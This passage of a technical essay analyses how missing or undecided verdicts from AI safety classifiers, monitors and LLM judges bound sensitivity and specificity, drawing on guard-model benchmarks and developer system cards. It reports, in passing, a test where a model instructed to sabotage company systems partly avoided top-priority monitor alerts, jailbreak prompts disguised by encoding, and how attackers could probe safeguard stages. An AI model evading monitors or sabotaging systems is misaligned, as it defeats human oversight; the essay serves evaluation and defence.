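$$\text{specificity} = 1 - \frac{RH}{B}\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right).$$

Harsh and colleagues publish everything this requires for the 4B model:

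| | Recall | Precision | False alarms | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose mode | 46.75% | 89.12% | about 2,480 | 93.1% |
| Strict mode | 83.97% | 68.79% | about 16,530 | 54.0% |

With 43,393 harmful and 35,938 benign items, the sensitivity band is 46.8–84.0% and the specificity band is 54.0–93.1%. These bands leave out failed outputs. Among the 14 guard models ranked by recall, Qwen3Guard comes first in strict mode and would be tenth in loose mode.

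They justify strict mode by arguing that catching 37% more harmful content outweighs the extra false alarms. But the model labeled 39.1% of the benign items controversial, compared with 37.2% of the harmful ones. About 53% of the controversial items were harmful, slightly less than the 54.7% for the test set as a whole, so on this benchmark the label is almost no help in predicting whether an item is harmful. Flagging all the controversial items adds hits and false alarms in nearly the same proportion as flagging items at random.

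Harsh and colleagues also defend the merger by arguing that a production system has to block or allow each item, so a third output gives it no guidance. But the system could send controversial items to a reviewer. Whether that is practical depends on the volume, which here would be 38% of all items.

### How later evaluations collapse the label

Other evaluators have used several conventions for the third label. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which tests ways of detecting harmful behaviour by AI agents, counts "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode). On the TraceSafe benchmark, the 4B model had a precision of 1.00 but a recall below 0.01. Because strict mode already counts every "controversial" item as unsafe, no other reading of the third label could raise this recall, although a good reviewer who also checked the items labelled safe might.

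*Agent Safety From Within* derives a continuous score from Qwen3Guard by adding the probability of "controversial" to that of "unsafe". An operator with access to those probabilities could therefore set two cutoffs and create an ordinary gray zone. Wang and Li object that, because Qwen3Guard writes its verdict as text, an operator has to accept or reject all controversial items together and can't tune a cutoff. The first point is true of the two modes, but the continuous score makes a tunable cutoff possible.

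*TWGuard* (2026) reports both modes for the 8B model on 665 prompts from Taiwan, a fifth of them harmful. Strict mode had the higher F1 but three times the false positive rate, at 3.9%, so specificity ranges from about 96% to 99% depending on the mode. Of the 21 false alarms in strict mode, 18 concerned politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, which the annotators considered ordinary civic discussion.

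*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) also reports the two modes in separate rows. In one of its multilingual comparisons, the 8B Qwen3Guard model averages 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode, the reverse of their order on RTP-LX. The smallest YuFeng-XGuard model averages 83.6, so it appears better than Qwen3Guard in strict mode but worse in loose mode.

Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, use Qwen3Guard-8B as a judge of Arabic language models. They send each model 49,620 harmful prompts and report the share of replies that the judge considers unsafe:

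| Model under test | Unsafe | Controversial | Loose rate | Strict rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALLaM 2 | 760 | 1,431 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Fanar 2 | 2,075 | 2,500 | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Karnak 1 | 4,531 | 5,292 | 9.1% | 19.8% |

The strict rate is more than twice the loose rate for every model, but the models rank in the same order on both. These ranges reflect the judge's labels, and the true share of unsafe replies could lie outside them.

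Abdelnasser and colleagues use strict mode for their main analyses. On 1,440 replies that people had also labelled, the judge caught 89.0% of the 610 unsafe replies, and its overall accuracy of 84.7% implies a specificity of about 82%. They give no loose-mode results for this check, so it provides only the flag-all corner, which is the upper bound on sensitivity and the lower bound on specificity. Loose mode would catch fewer unsafe replies, but its overall accuracy might be just as high.

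Evaluators also reduce longer scales to two labels. Zhang and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 on their judge's five-point scale as safe and scores of 1 to 3 as unsafe.

### When the correct label is in doubt

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is a classifier output, so it adds a column to the table. NVIDIA's "Needs Caution" looks similar but is an annotator's judgement about the correct answer, so it adds a row of items that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly benign.

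That row can be large. The Aegis test set from Ghosh and colleagues has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 marked "Needs Caution". A classifier that flags only the 639 unsafe items has a sensitivity of 100% if "Needs Caution" counts as safe, but 81.2% (639/787) if it counts as unsafe. A classifier that also flags the 148 ambiguous items has perfect sensitivity and specificity if "Needs Caution" counts as unsafe, but its specificity is only 73.6% (412/560) if it counts as safe.

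According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), evaluations of the Aegis models always count the ambiguous items as unsafe. This helps explain why NVIDIA's two models score differently on their own test set. They rank the items equally well, with the same area under the precision-recall curve (0.941), but the permissive model was trained to pass ambiguous items and is marked wrong each time it does. If the Qwen team counted these items the same way, some of strict mode's advantage on Aegis has the same cause.

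The bounds can account for such items. Suppose that the test set of the running example has another 40 items whose correct label the annotators can't settle. The classifier flags 15 of them, passes 10 and abstains on 15. Each of the 40 items could be harmful or benign, and each abstention could become a flag or a pass.

Calling a contested item harmful adds one to the denominator of sensitivity, and it adds one to the numerator only if the system flags the item. Sensitivity is therefore lowest when the contested items that get through are harmful and the flagged ones are benign. All abstentions become passes, so the 10 passed items and the 15 abstentions join the 200 harmful items as misses:

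$$\frac{150}{200 + 10 + 15} = \frac{150}{225} = 66.7\%.$$

It is highest when every abstention becomes a flag, the contested items that the system flags are harmful, and the 10 passed ones are benign:

$$\frac{150 + 30 + 15 + 15}{200 + 15 + 15} = \frac{210}{230} = 91.3\%.$$

In general, if the classifier flags $C_F$ contested items, passes $C_P$ and abstains on $C_A$, then

$$\frac{F_H}{H + C_P + C_A} \;\le\; \text{sensitivity} \;\le\; \frac{F_H + A_H + C_F + C_A}{H + C_F + C_A}.$$

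The same argument for benign items gives a specificity between 920/1,030 (89.3%) and 995/1,025 (97.1%).

These four extremes can't be combined freely, unlike the bounds for items with settled labels. Sensitivity reaches its minimum only if the 15 contested abstentions are harmful, and specificity reaches its minimum only if the same 15 are benign. The two maxima conflict in the same way. The lowest sensitivity also can't occur with the highest specificity, or the highest sensitivity with the lowest specificity, because each pair requires opposite labels for all the contested items that the classifier flagged or passed. So no corner of the rectangle is possible. When sensitivity is 66.7%, for example, there are 1,015 benign items, and specificity lies between 90.6% and 95.6%.

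An evaluator can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating a policy for the contested items:

| The 40 contested items are | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left out | 75.0–90.0% | 92.0–97.0% |
| All harmful | 68.8–87.5% | 92.0–97.0% |
| All benign | 75.0–90.0% | 89.4–95.7% |
| Each harmful or benign | 66.7–91.3% | 89.3–97.1% |

The contested items are only 3% of the enlarged test set, but in the last row they widen the sensitivity band from 15 points to almost 25. They affect sensitivity more than specificity because the set has far fewer harmful items than benign ones. The share of contested items can be much larger than 3%. Two experts labelled the 1,440 Arabic replies for Abdelnasser and colleagues and disagreed on the safety of 14% of them before a third person decided. NVIDIA's annotators agreed with each other only about 74% of the time.

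Rechecking doubtful labels is a good idea, but the result depends on which labels are rechecked. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviews its model's remaining benchmark errors and concludes that most of the apparent misses were mislabelled prompts. That may be right, but a review limited to errors can only raise the score, because every corrected label turns an error into a success. Some apparent successes may also rest on wrong labels, and finding those requires reviewing items from all parts of the table.

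Doubtful labels may also explain why Qwen3Guard's third label was so uninformative for Harsh and colleagues. All their benign items come from a collection with automatic toxicity scores, and they counted an item as harmful if it scored above 0.5. Of the 35,938 benign items, 28,459 scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so most were close to the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 increases Qwen3Guard's strict-mode sensitivity from 71.2% to 92.3%, although the model's output is the same.

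## How AI judges and developers' reports handle missing verdicts

Unlike a person or model that gives a doubtful label, an AI judge may give no label at all. Three studies from 2026 report how many grades their judges failed to return, and each handles the missing grades differently.

### Judges that return no grade

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a small language model for Brazilian Portuguese, evaluated partly on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, in which an AI judge scores answers from 1 to 10. The judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the six safety items for every model tested, whatever the answer was. Claude's API returns such a refusal as a normal response with a special stop code, not as an error, so the scoring script averaged the four remaining scores, and the reports didn't mention the other two. Menezes and colleagues then searched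 their older results and found the same refusals in all eight files they had produced with this benchmark.

Losing a third of the scores matters a lot. For a score with ten levels, the bounds on the average are nine times the missing share apart, which is three points here:

| Model | Average over four items | Range over all six |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tucano2-qwen | 9.75 | 6.8–9.8 |
| Manacá, final version | 9.00 | 6.3–9.3 |
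| Best of the other four models | 4.75 | 3.5–6.5 |

Manacá's range slightly overlaps the range of a model that scored about half as much. Their order would reverse only if Manacá deserved the lowest score on both missing items and the other model deserved the highest, which is unlikely. But Tucano2-qwen's lead over Manacá is so narrow that one different score could reverse it.

Menezes and colleagues base their main safety claim on a larger test with 218 harmful prompts. The final model refused 97.2% of them, according to a simple rule for recognising refusals. They then read the six responses that the rule had not recognised as refusals. Four were refusals in unusual wording and one was a real failure, so they reported a harmful compliance rate of 1 in 218, or 0.46%. That accounts for only five of the six responses. If the sixth was also a failure, the rate is 0.92%.

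In Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, the judge's refusals are visible because a person filled them in. Dahir sent 100 harmful prompts in English and the same 100 in Somali to four open models, and a Claude model classified each of the 800 responses as refused, complied or unclear. The judge declined 34 of them (4.25%), which Dahir, a native speaker, labelled by hand. Another four calls failed for technical reasons, and simple retries fixed those. Combining the hand labels with the overall counts gives the refusal rate for each kind of response:

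| Response | Total | Judge declined | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English, refused | 379 | 12 | 3.2% |
| English, complied | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Somali, refused | 97 | 2 | 2.1% |
| Somali, complied | 30 | 3 | 10.0% |
| Somali, unclear | 273 | 17 | 6.2% |

All 12 English responses that the judge declined to assess were refusals containing little or nothing harmful, so the prompt alone probably caused the judge to decline. In Somali, the judge declined a larger share of the harmful answers than of the refusals, but with only three harmful answers and two refusals declined, this is weak evidence of a pattern.

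The missing verdicts would not have changed Dahir's main finding, because the effect was so large. Averaged over the four models, the refusal rate was 94.75% in English and 24.25% in Somali, a difference of 70.5 percentage points. Without the hand labels, the difference would lie between 62.5 and 71 points, and dropping the 34 rows would give 69.5.

Dahir also relabelled a random sample of 80 rows to check the judge. The judge had declined to grade six of them, and Dahir's labels matched the judge's on the other 74. This supports the judge's labels on the rows it graded. The 34 hand labels have no such check, because one person assigned them all.

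The "unclear" label raises a similar problem to a missing verdict, although it is itself a verdict on the response. It covers answers that are incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. In Somali, Gemma-2-9B refused 60 prompts, complied with 10 and gave 30 unclear answers, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 25, complied with 4 and gave 71 unclear answers. Both models' refusal rates are about 86% when unclear answers are excluded, but 60% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen when they are included. An incoherent answer gives the user no harmful help, but it also doesn't show that the model recognised the request as harmful. On 50 harmless Somali prompts, none of Qwen's answers were on topic, so poor Somali explains much of its low refusal rate. Dahir therefore calls the result a gap in explicit refusals, not in harmful help.

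The third study has far more missing verdicts, and the researchers count them in a way that makes the models look safer. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested whether giving a model documents to consult makes it more likely to answer harmful questions. They asked five models 346 questions under four conditions, producing 6,920 responses. A Claude model judged whether each response conveyed the harmful information in a reference answer. It returned an empty label for 5% of the responses, and the researchers counted these as "false", meaning the response had not conveyed the information. A second Claude model sorted 4,065 refusals by reason. It returned nothing for 4%, which the researchers put in the category "other".

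Indira Saravanan and Fraser don't explain the empty labels. Some may be refusals by the judge, since a script that reads only the text of the reply could record a refusal as an empty string. Whatever the cause, counting them as "false" gives the lower bound on how often the models conveyed harmful information. How far the truth might lie above it depends on where the empty labels fell:

| Condition | Harmful information conveyed, average of five models | If 5% of labels were empty in each condition | If all the empty labels fell here |
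|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A document contains the answer | 66.2% | up to 71.2% | up to 86.2% |
| Documents are harmless and off topic | 1.7% | up to 6.7% | up to 21.7% |

The first row still shows that models often pass on harmful information when a document contains it. The second row is much less certain, because even if the empty labels were spread evenly, it would have about three times as many unjudged responses as harmful ones. The true figure is probably close to 1.7%, since these documents give the model no harmful information to pass on, but this estimate relies on the experiment's design rather than a measurement.

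The "other" category has a milder version of the problem. Indira Saravanan and Fraser reread responses in it and found that most could count as safety refusals. Counting empty labels as "other" therefore probably understates how often the models refused because a request was harmful.

### Refusals by the monitor and by the labeller

A refusal by the classifier under test has a different effect from a refusal by the judge that supplies the correct labels. If the classifier refuses to assess a harmful item, the evaluator still knows the item is harmful, so it stays in the harmful row as an abstention and the denominator doesn't change. If the judge refuses to label an item, the evaluator doesn't know which row it belongs in and usually drops it, which shrinks the denominator.

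The running example, with 150 of 200 harmful items flagged, 20 passed and 30 undecided, has a sensitivity band of 75–90%. Suppose that 20 more verdicts go missing:

| What happens to 20 harmful items | Sensitivity band |
|---|---:|
| The monitor refuses 20 items it used to flag | 65–90% |
| The monitor refuses the 20 items it used to pass | 75–100% |
| The labeller refuses 20 items that the monitor flags, and the evaluator drops them | 72.2–88.9% |
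| The labeller refuses the 20 items that the monitor passes, and the evaluator drops them | 83.3–100% |

The band widens without shifting in the first two rows, but it shifts in the last two. The final row is the dangerous one because its lower bound of 83.3% is higher than the system's sensitivity would be if nobody reviewed the abstentions. An evaluator who keeps the unlabelled items can instead treat them as contested labels, which gives wider but valid bounds.

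The monitor and the labelling judge can refuse the same item, especially if they come from the same developer and share much of their safety training. Suppose the monitor's 30 harmful abstentions include 10 refusals, and the judge refuses the same 10 items. Once the evaluator drops those items, the monitor appears to abstain on 20 of 190 harmful items, or 10.5%, when it actually abstains on 30 of 200, or 15%. Using a judge from a different developer reduces this overlap, as does having a person label the items the judge refuses.

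Many studies use the judge's verdicts to measure an outcome, such as the share of a chat model's responses that are unsafe, rather than to test a monitor. If the judge refuses to give a verdict, that outcome is missing and Manski's bounds apply. The lower bound on the unsafe rate counts every refusal as "safe", and the upper bound counts every refusal as "unsafe".

### When the refusals cluster on severe content

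If the judge refused items at random, dropping the missing verdicts would only shrink the sample. Safety training makes random refusal unlikely. A model that declines some material will decline the most alarming material first, and those are the cases a safety team most needs to know about.

An invented example shows the size of the error. A chat model answers 900 ordinary harmful prompts and 100 severe ones. It gives unsafe answers to 5% of the ordinary prompts (45) and 40% of the severe ones (40), so its true unsafe rate is 8.5%. The judge's refusals can distort this figure in two ways:

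| What the judge refuses | Unsafe rate after dropping refusals | Bounds with refusals kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 60 of the severe prompts, whatever the answer | 6.5% | 6.1–12.1% |
| The 40 unsafe answers to severe prompts | 4.7% | 4.5–8.5% |

The second row assumes that the judge reacts to the prompt, as it did in the evaluation of Manacá. Every model then loses the same prompts, so a ranking on the remaining prompts is still fair, although it hardly covers severe requests. The third row assumes that the judge reacts to the answer, which is worse for comparisons because it helps the worst model most. If a second chat model gave unsafe answers to 80 of the severe prompts, its true rate would be 12.5%. If the judge refused those 80 answers, the second model's measured rate would be 4.9%, almost the same as the first model's 4.7%.

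Refusals of both kinds could easily occur in one study. Comparing how often the judge refuses for each target model on the same prompts distinguishes them, which an overall refusal rate doesn't do. If the judge refuses equally often for all models, the prompts are probably the cause. If it refuses more often for the models that otherwise look less safe, the answers are probably the cause, and dropping the refusals would make those models look safer than they are. Menezes and colleagues recommend that evaluators record the judge's refusals for each item, which would make this comparison possible.

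The prompts with missing verdicts also tend to be the ones where unsafe responses would do the most harm. An evaluation without those verdicts can still correctly estimate the unsafe rate for ordinary harmful prompts. But if the judge never graded requests about weapons, for instance, readers can't assume that the rate applies to them.

### A study that shows every gap

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety classifiers on Chinese text, and their study contains missing verdicts of both kinds. They collected 37,660 responses from four chat models, most of them to prompts disguised by one of 21 methods, such as encoding the text or hiding a phrase in the first letters of its lines. Three strong AI models assigned the reference labels, a fourth settled disagreements, and human experts checked a share of the results. This procedure labelled 30,116 responses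 safe, 7,079 unsafe and 465 disputed.

Yang and colleagues exclude the 465 responses whose correct label is disputed from all rates. When a classifier itself answers "disputed", as Qwen3Guard can, they score that answer both as safe and as unsafe to show the full range of possible results. Qwen3Guard's sensitivity is 45.4% under one scoring and 60.2% under the other, with specificities of 93.2% and 85.1% respectively. They also exclude classifier outputs that no script can interpret, but report the number of valid outputs beside each result.

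The disputed labels make up only 1.2% of the data. All of them belong to disguised prompts, however, and 365 of the 465 come from the two methods that encode the prompt or the answer:

| Disguise | Safe | Unsafe | Disputed | Unsafe rate without disputed | Bounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Encoded prompt | 607 | 319 | 150 | 34.4% | 29.6–43.6% |
| Encoded answer | 1,750 | 187 | 215 | 9.7% | 8.7–18.7% |
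| The other 19 methods | 25,646 | 6,534 | 100 | 20.3% | 20.2–20.6% |

Dropping the disputed labels makes no difference for most disguises, but for encoded answers the true unsafe rate could be almost twice the published one. An encoding that makes a response hard for a classifier to read may also make it hard for the labellers to read, which would make the labels least reliable for the attacks where the test matters most.

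The uninterpretable outputs are the classifiers' own abstentions. NVIDIA's NeMo Guard had the most. Of the 35,043 disguised-prompt responses with a settled label, it gave no usable verdict on 594, or 1.7%. Yang and colleagues don't divide these into safe and unsafe responses, but their published rates are enough to do so approximately. If $R$ is the recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $P$ the precision, then the ratio of unsafe to safe responses among the valid outputs is

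$$\frac{\text{unsafe}}{\text{safe}} = \frac{P f}{R(1-P)} = \frac{0.5306 \times 0.0565}{0.2567 \times 0.4694} \approx 0.249.$$

So about 6,860 of the 34,449 valid outputs were for unsafe responses. The data contain 7,040 unsafe responses to disguised prompts, so about 180 of them have no valid output. NeMo Guard therefore failed on about 2.6% of the unsafe responses and 1.5% of the safe ones. Its sensitivity, published as 25.7%, lies between 25.0% and 27.6%, and its specificity, published as 94.4%, lies between 93.0% and 94.4%.

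The correction is small and doesn't change the conclusion that NeMo Guard misses most unsafe responses to disguised prompts. Readers can check this only because Yang and colleagues reported the number of valid outputs and the label counts. The rates alone don't show whether the classifier failed to give a valid output for 1% of the items or 30%.

Yang and colleagues counted three empty responses from the chat models as safe because an empty answer gives no harmful help. This is reasonable for a chat model, but an empty output from a monitor is different because the harmful material it should have caught is still there.

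### What OpenAI counts in its system cards

Developers report on their own monitors mainly in system cards, documents that describe a new model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes in some detail how its monitors pass cases from one stage to the next. The misuse monitor, which looks for dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity content, has two tiers. Several fast classifiers first check whether a conversation touches on one of these topics. If any classifier flags it, a slower reasoning model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

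A flag from the first tier is thus only a referral to the second. OpenAI rightly reports the performance of the two tiers together, because their combined decision is what affects the user. The test set consists of borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's own investigations, and synthetic examples. Testing on these cases helps find weaknesses, but a false positive rate measured on borderline cases would be a poor guide to how often the monitor interrupts ordinary users.

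For higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers reads the model's internal activations while it writes. If they detect a warning sign, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The system blocks the reply if the check confirms harm and otherwise resumes it. Taken literally, "otherwise" includes a check that times out or returns nothing, so the system would let the reply through by default. OpenAI may well handle failures differently in practice, and could clarify this by adding a sentence on what happens when the check fails.

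The correct decision also depends on the user. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and looser ones to vetted researchers, so the same request for help with a software exploit could count as harmful under one configuration and benign under another. Sensitivity and specificity therefore apply only to the configuration in which they were measured, even if another uses identical classifiers.

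Anthropic monitors cybersecurity misuse of Claude Mythos Preview with classifiers that cover three categories of activity, according to *Section 3*, a summary of part of that model's system card. When classifiers cover several categories, their sensitivity depends on which categories lead to a block and which the developer only records.

A second OpenAI monitor looks for misaligned behaviour by the model, such as deleting data the user didn't ask it to delete. It runs alongside the model and can pause or end a conversation when it finds a serious problem. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and resume. For certain stateless API requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause anything automatically. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to its older Chat Completions API, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. OpenAI warns that harmful actions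 can happen before the monitor intervenes.

These differences matter because the bounds assume that a flag is not later reversed. If a user can resume a paused conversation, the pause is closer to an abstention, with the user as the reviewer. If the monitor can only send an alert, it has detected the action without preventing it. A single detection rate would cover all these cases, although the resulting harm would differ greatly between them.

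A monitor's sensitivity can depend heavily on what counts as a flag, as OpenAI's internal monitoring shows. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage company systems while doing ordinary coding work. A monitor that had access to Astra's reasoning and actions, and was tuned to catch as much as possible, missed almost no sabotage. The production system gives each alert a priority, and only top-priority alerts page the security team. Astra had some success at avoiding top-priority alerts. A lower-priority alert isn't a miss, but it doesn't stop the sabotage immediately either, so the production system's sensitivity depends on whether someone reads these alerts in time.

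### Metrics, denominators and missing grades

Most figures in these cards come from automated graders or monitors, which can fail to return a verdict, like any other classifier. The next table includes evaluations from the Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Some test the model's own refusals rather than a separate monitor, but the counting problem is the same. "Not stated" in the fourth column means the evaluation's description doesn't mention missing grades.

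| Evaluation | Metric | Test set | Missing or undecided cases | Results by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, challenging prompts | Share of responses that are not unsafe | Conversations modelled on difficult real cases | Not stated | By type of harm |
| GPT-5.5, typical traffic | Estimated share of turns that violate a policy | Recent conversations with the last reply regenerated | Not stated | By type of harm |
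| Astra, simulated coding work | Flags for serious misalignment | 54,218 internal coding tasks | Not stated | The monitor's flags are the only labels |
| Astra, monitorability tests | A score that combines sensitivity and specificity | Tasks with a grader's label | Results with too few usable cases left out | Combined in one score |
| Astra, biology refusals | Share safe, or share not refused needlessly | Severe, dual-use and benign prompts | Not stated | Yes |
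| Astra, outside biology test | Share refused and share allowed | Requests to refuse and benign requests | Evasive answers count as refusals | Yes |

The last row comes closest to giving the sensitivity and specificity of a complete system. The research group SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. Reporting both figures shows that Astra catches more harmful requests than Sol but also blocks more harmless ones. Evasive answers, which are a form of undecided case, count as refusals. A panel of models decides whether an answer avoids the substance of the question.

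OpenAI's biology refusal test also separates dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and dangerous applications, from severe and benign ones. Astra scored 99.8% on the severe prompts, 97.0% on the dual-use prompts and 97.8% on the benign ones. Giving the dual-use prompts their own row avoids labeling them all harmful or all benign.

The simulated coding test has the clearest denominators. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks by its own employees, had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol regenerate the final turn, and ran a monitor over the results. The monitor flagged serious misalignment in 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%), a reduction of 53%. The reduction changed little, to about 57%, when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed signs of recognizing that it was in a test.

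No similar check is possible for missing verdicts, and with events this rare, a few could matter. If the monitor had returned no verdict on 39 of Astra's tasks (0.07%), Astra could have had anywhere from 34 to 73 flags, and in the worst case its advantage over Sol could disappear. All 39 are unlikely to be serious violations, but a judge's refusals could well cluster on tasks that involve hacking or stolen credentials. The missing shares in the studies of judges were also far larger, at 4% to 5%. A statement that the monitor returned a verdict on every task would remove the doubt.

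The estimates for GPT-5.5 on typical traffic have the same weakness. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns would violate its harassment policy before other safeguards intervene. If the grader had failed on 0.1% of turns, the true rate could be as high as 0.156%, almost three times the estimate. OpenAI warns that these estimates can be substantially biased for other reasons, such as differences between the reconstructed conversations and the real ones.

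A metric's name can also imply how to count responses without a grade. For the challenging prompts, the GPT-5.5 card reports the share of responses that are "not unsafe", which, read literally, includes ungraded responses as successes. The Astra card calls its equivalent measure the "safe completion rate", a name that would make them failures. The two measures are identical when every response has a grade.

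These scores depend on correct labels too. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on the challenging hate prompts, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, count a faithful translation of harmful content as unsafe. An evaluator has to choose one policy on translations before combining the two sets of results.

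The monitorability tests measure how well a monitor can infer what a model did from its reasoning or actions. Their score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², is based on the product of sensitivity and specificity, which is the square of their geometric mean. It behaves like F1 when verdicts are missing. In the running example, the product is 82.8% if every abstention counts as a flag and 72.8% if every abstention counts as a pass. Its full range is from 69.0% at the saboteur corner to 87.3% at the oracle corner. The decided-only product, 85.4%, is near the top of that range.

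A product also doesn't show which of the two rates changed. A score of 72% could mean a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, or the reverse, and these would be very different monitors. OpenAI explains some of the differences in words. For example, it attributes part of Astra's apparent advantage in one test to only two misses by the monitor on the older model. It also treats a result as unreliable if there are fewer than three positive cases or, in other kinds of test, too few cases with a detectable effect. This rule is sensible, and reporting the number of positive cases behind each result would let readers apply a stricter one.

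Some of the outside evaluations in the Astra card report their denominators, which takes only a few words. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack real-looking targets on a simulated internet during a cybersecurity exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left internet access open, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. If the 499 means that one run of 500 produced no usable result, readers can calculate that the first rate is between 12.0% and 12.2%, so the missing run makes little difference.

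### Reasons to withhold detail

The safeguards chapter of the Astra card is a public summary of an internal report. OpenAI says it doesn't publish the full version because it contains information that could help attackers. Its own testing supports this concern. OpenAI found that telling outside testers which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt let them look for weak points much more systematically than ordinary users could. Publishing results for each stage, or examples that slipped through, could give real attackers some of the same advantage.

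Privacy is another constraint. OpenAI promises some customers not to retain their data, so it cannot always explain afterwards why the monitor paused a conversation, and it may be unable to establish whether the pause was justified. Developers also have a commercial reason not to report undecided cases, though OpenAI doesn't mention it. A developer that reports them may look worse than a competitor that silently drops them.

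A developer could still publish totals for a fixed test set, reporting how many harmful items and how many benign items the complete system blocked, let through or left without a verdict. Publishing these six numbers wouldn't disclose the prompts, the cutoffs or the stage at which a case failed. OpenAI already publishes comparable totals, such as 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, and the percentages of harmful and benign requests that Astra refused or allowed in SecureBio's test.

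An attacker might still learn from a large number of undecided harmful items that causing abstentions is worth trying. The risk is greatest if the developer also reveals what causes abstentions and that the system lets undecided items through. Developers can report the totals without the causes. They can also merge small categories, since a count for one narrow topic could point to a particular weakness. Some default actions are public anyway, such as what Azure does when its filter is down.

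Developers have even less reason to keep the grader's missing verdicts confidential, because these describe the evaluation and not the deployed safeguards. A developer could report how many responses its grader failed to grade, how many of those were refusals, and whether it counted the ungraded responses as safe, counted them as unsafe or dropped them. In their own reports, Menezes and colleagues printed the number of graded items beside each score and the number of refusals for each model.

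## Narrowing the band by measuring what happens next

The band is wide because it allows for any reviewer, even one who gets every case wrong. Once an evaluator measures what the actual reviewer does with the abstentions, the band shrinks to a single estimate with some sampling error.

### A scaled copy of the reviewer's ROC square

Let $r$ be the share of harmful abstentions that the reviewer flags, and $q$ the share of benign abstentions that the reviewer passes. These are the reviewer's own sensitivity and specificity on the cases the classifier left open. For the whole system,

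$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{F_H + r\,A_H}{H}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{P_B + q\,A_B}{B}.$$

Suppose the reviewer in the running example flags 80% of the 30 harmful abstentions and passes 90% of the 50 benign ones. That adds 24 correct flags and 45 correct passes. The system's sensitivity is then (150 + 24)/200, or 87.0%, and its specificity is (920 + 45)/1,000, or 96.5%.

Geometrically, the formula shrinks the reviewer's ROC plot, a square that runs from 0 to 100% on both axes, to 5% of its width and 15% of its height, and places its lower left corner at the pass-all point. The resulting rectangle contains the system's possible results. This reviewer's false positive rate of 10% and sensitivity of 80% give the system a false positive rate of 3.5% and a sensitivity of 87.0%. If the reviewer is a second model with an adjustable cutoff, its whole ROC curve fits inside the rectangle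 at the reduced scale.

A reviewer who guesses puts the system on the line between passing all abstentions and flagging all of them. Flagging a random 80% of the abstentions also gives an expected sensitivity of 87.0%, but with a false positive rate of 7% instead of 3.5%.

The scaling shrinks measurement errors too. If the estimate of $r$ is off by 10 points, the system's sensitivity is off by only 1.5. Catching 24 of 30 items is thin evidence about a reviewer, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. For the system, this translates to 84.2% to 88.8%, less than a third of the original band. (The interval leaves out the sampling error in the classifier's own results.)

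By the same formula, the reviewer has to catch at least two-thirds of the harmful abstentions for the system to reach a sensitivity of 85%.

A reviewer may be unable to decide some cases, so review may only narrow the band rather than reduce it to a single value. If the reviewer flags 22 of the 30 harmful abstentions, passes 5 and cannot decide 3, the system's sensitivity lies between 86.0% and 87.5%.

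### Test the reviewer on the abstentions

This formula should use the reviewer's accuracy on gray-zone items rather than ordinary ones. Gray-zone items are hard for the classifier, and many will also be hard for a person. If the reviewer catches 95% of harmful items in a random sample but only 80% of those in the queue, using the 95% would predict 1.5 misses among the 30 harmful abstentions, when the reviewer would actually miss 6.

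Some reviewers do far worse than 80%. The paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and a reviewer as inattentive as they were would raise the example's sensitivity from 75% to only 77%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the testers weren't working through a short queue of doubtful cases, but it is a good reason not to assume that human review works.

*Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) points out that results after review also depend on which readers see the cases, what additional imaging they have, and how they resolve disagreements. For a content moderator, the equivalent might be whether they see the whole conversation or only one message. Parmigiani adds that a person's success rate may differ between score ranges. If it does, moving the cutoffs changes $r$ and $q$, and the evaluator has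 to measure them again.

### When reviewers can't see everything

So far the reviewer has seen every abstention. Suppose instead that the reviewer has time for one in five, picked at random, and the rest pass by default. On average, 6 of the 30 harmful abstentions reach the reviewer, who catches 4.8 of them. Sensitivity is then (150 + 4.8)/200, or 77.4%.

| Abstentions reviewed | Default for the rest | Sensitivity | Specificity |
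|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Pass | 75.0% | 97.0% |
| One in five | Pass | 77.4% | 96.9% |
| All | None needed | 87.0% | 96.5% |
| One in five | Flag | 89.4% | 92.9% |
| None | Flag | 90.0% | 92.0% |

With so little review, the default action affects sensitivity much more than the reviewer does. Switching the default from pass to flag raises sensitivity by 12 points, while the reviewer adds 2.4 points to a system that passes by default.

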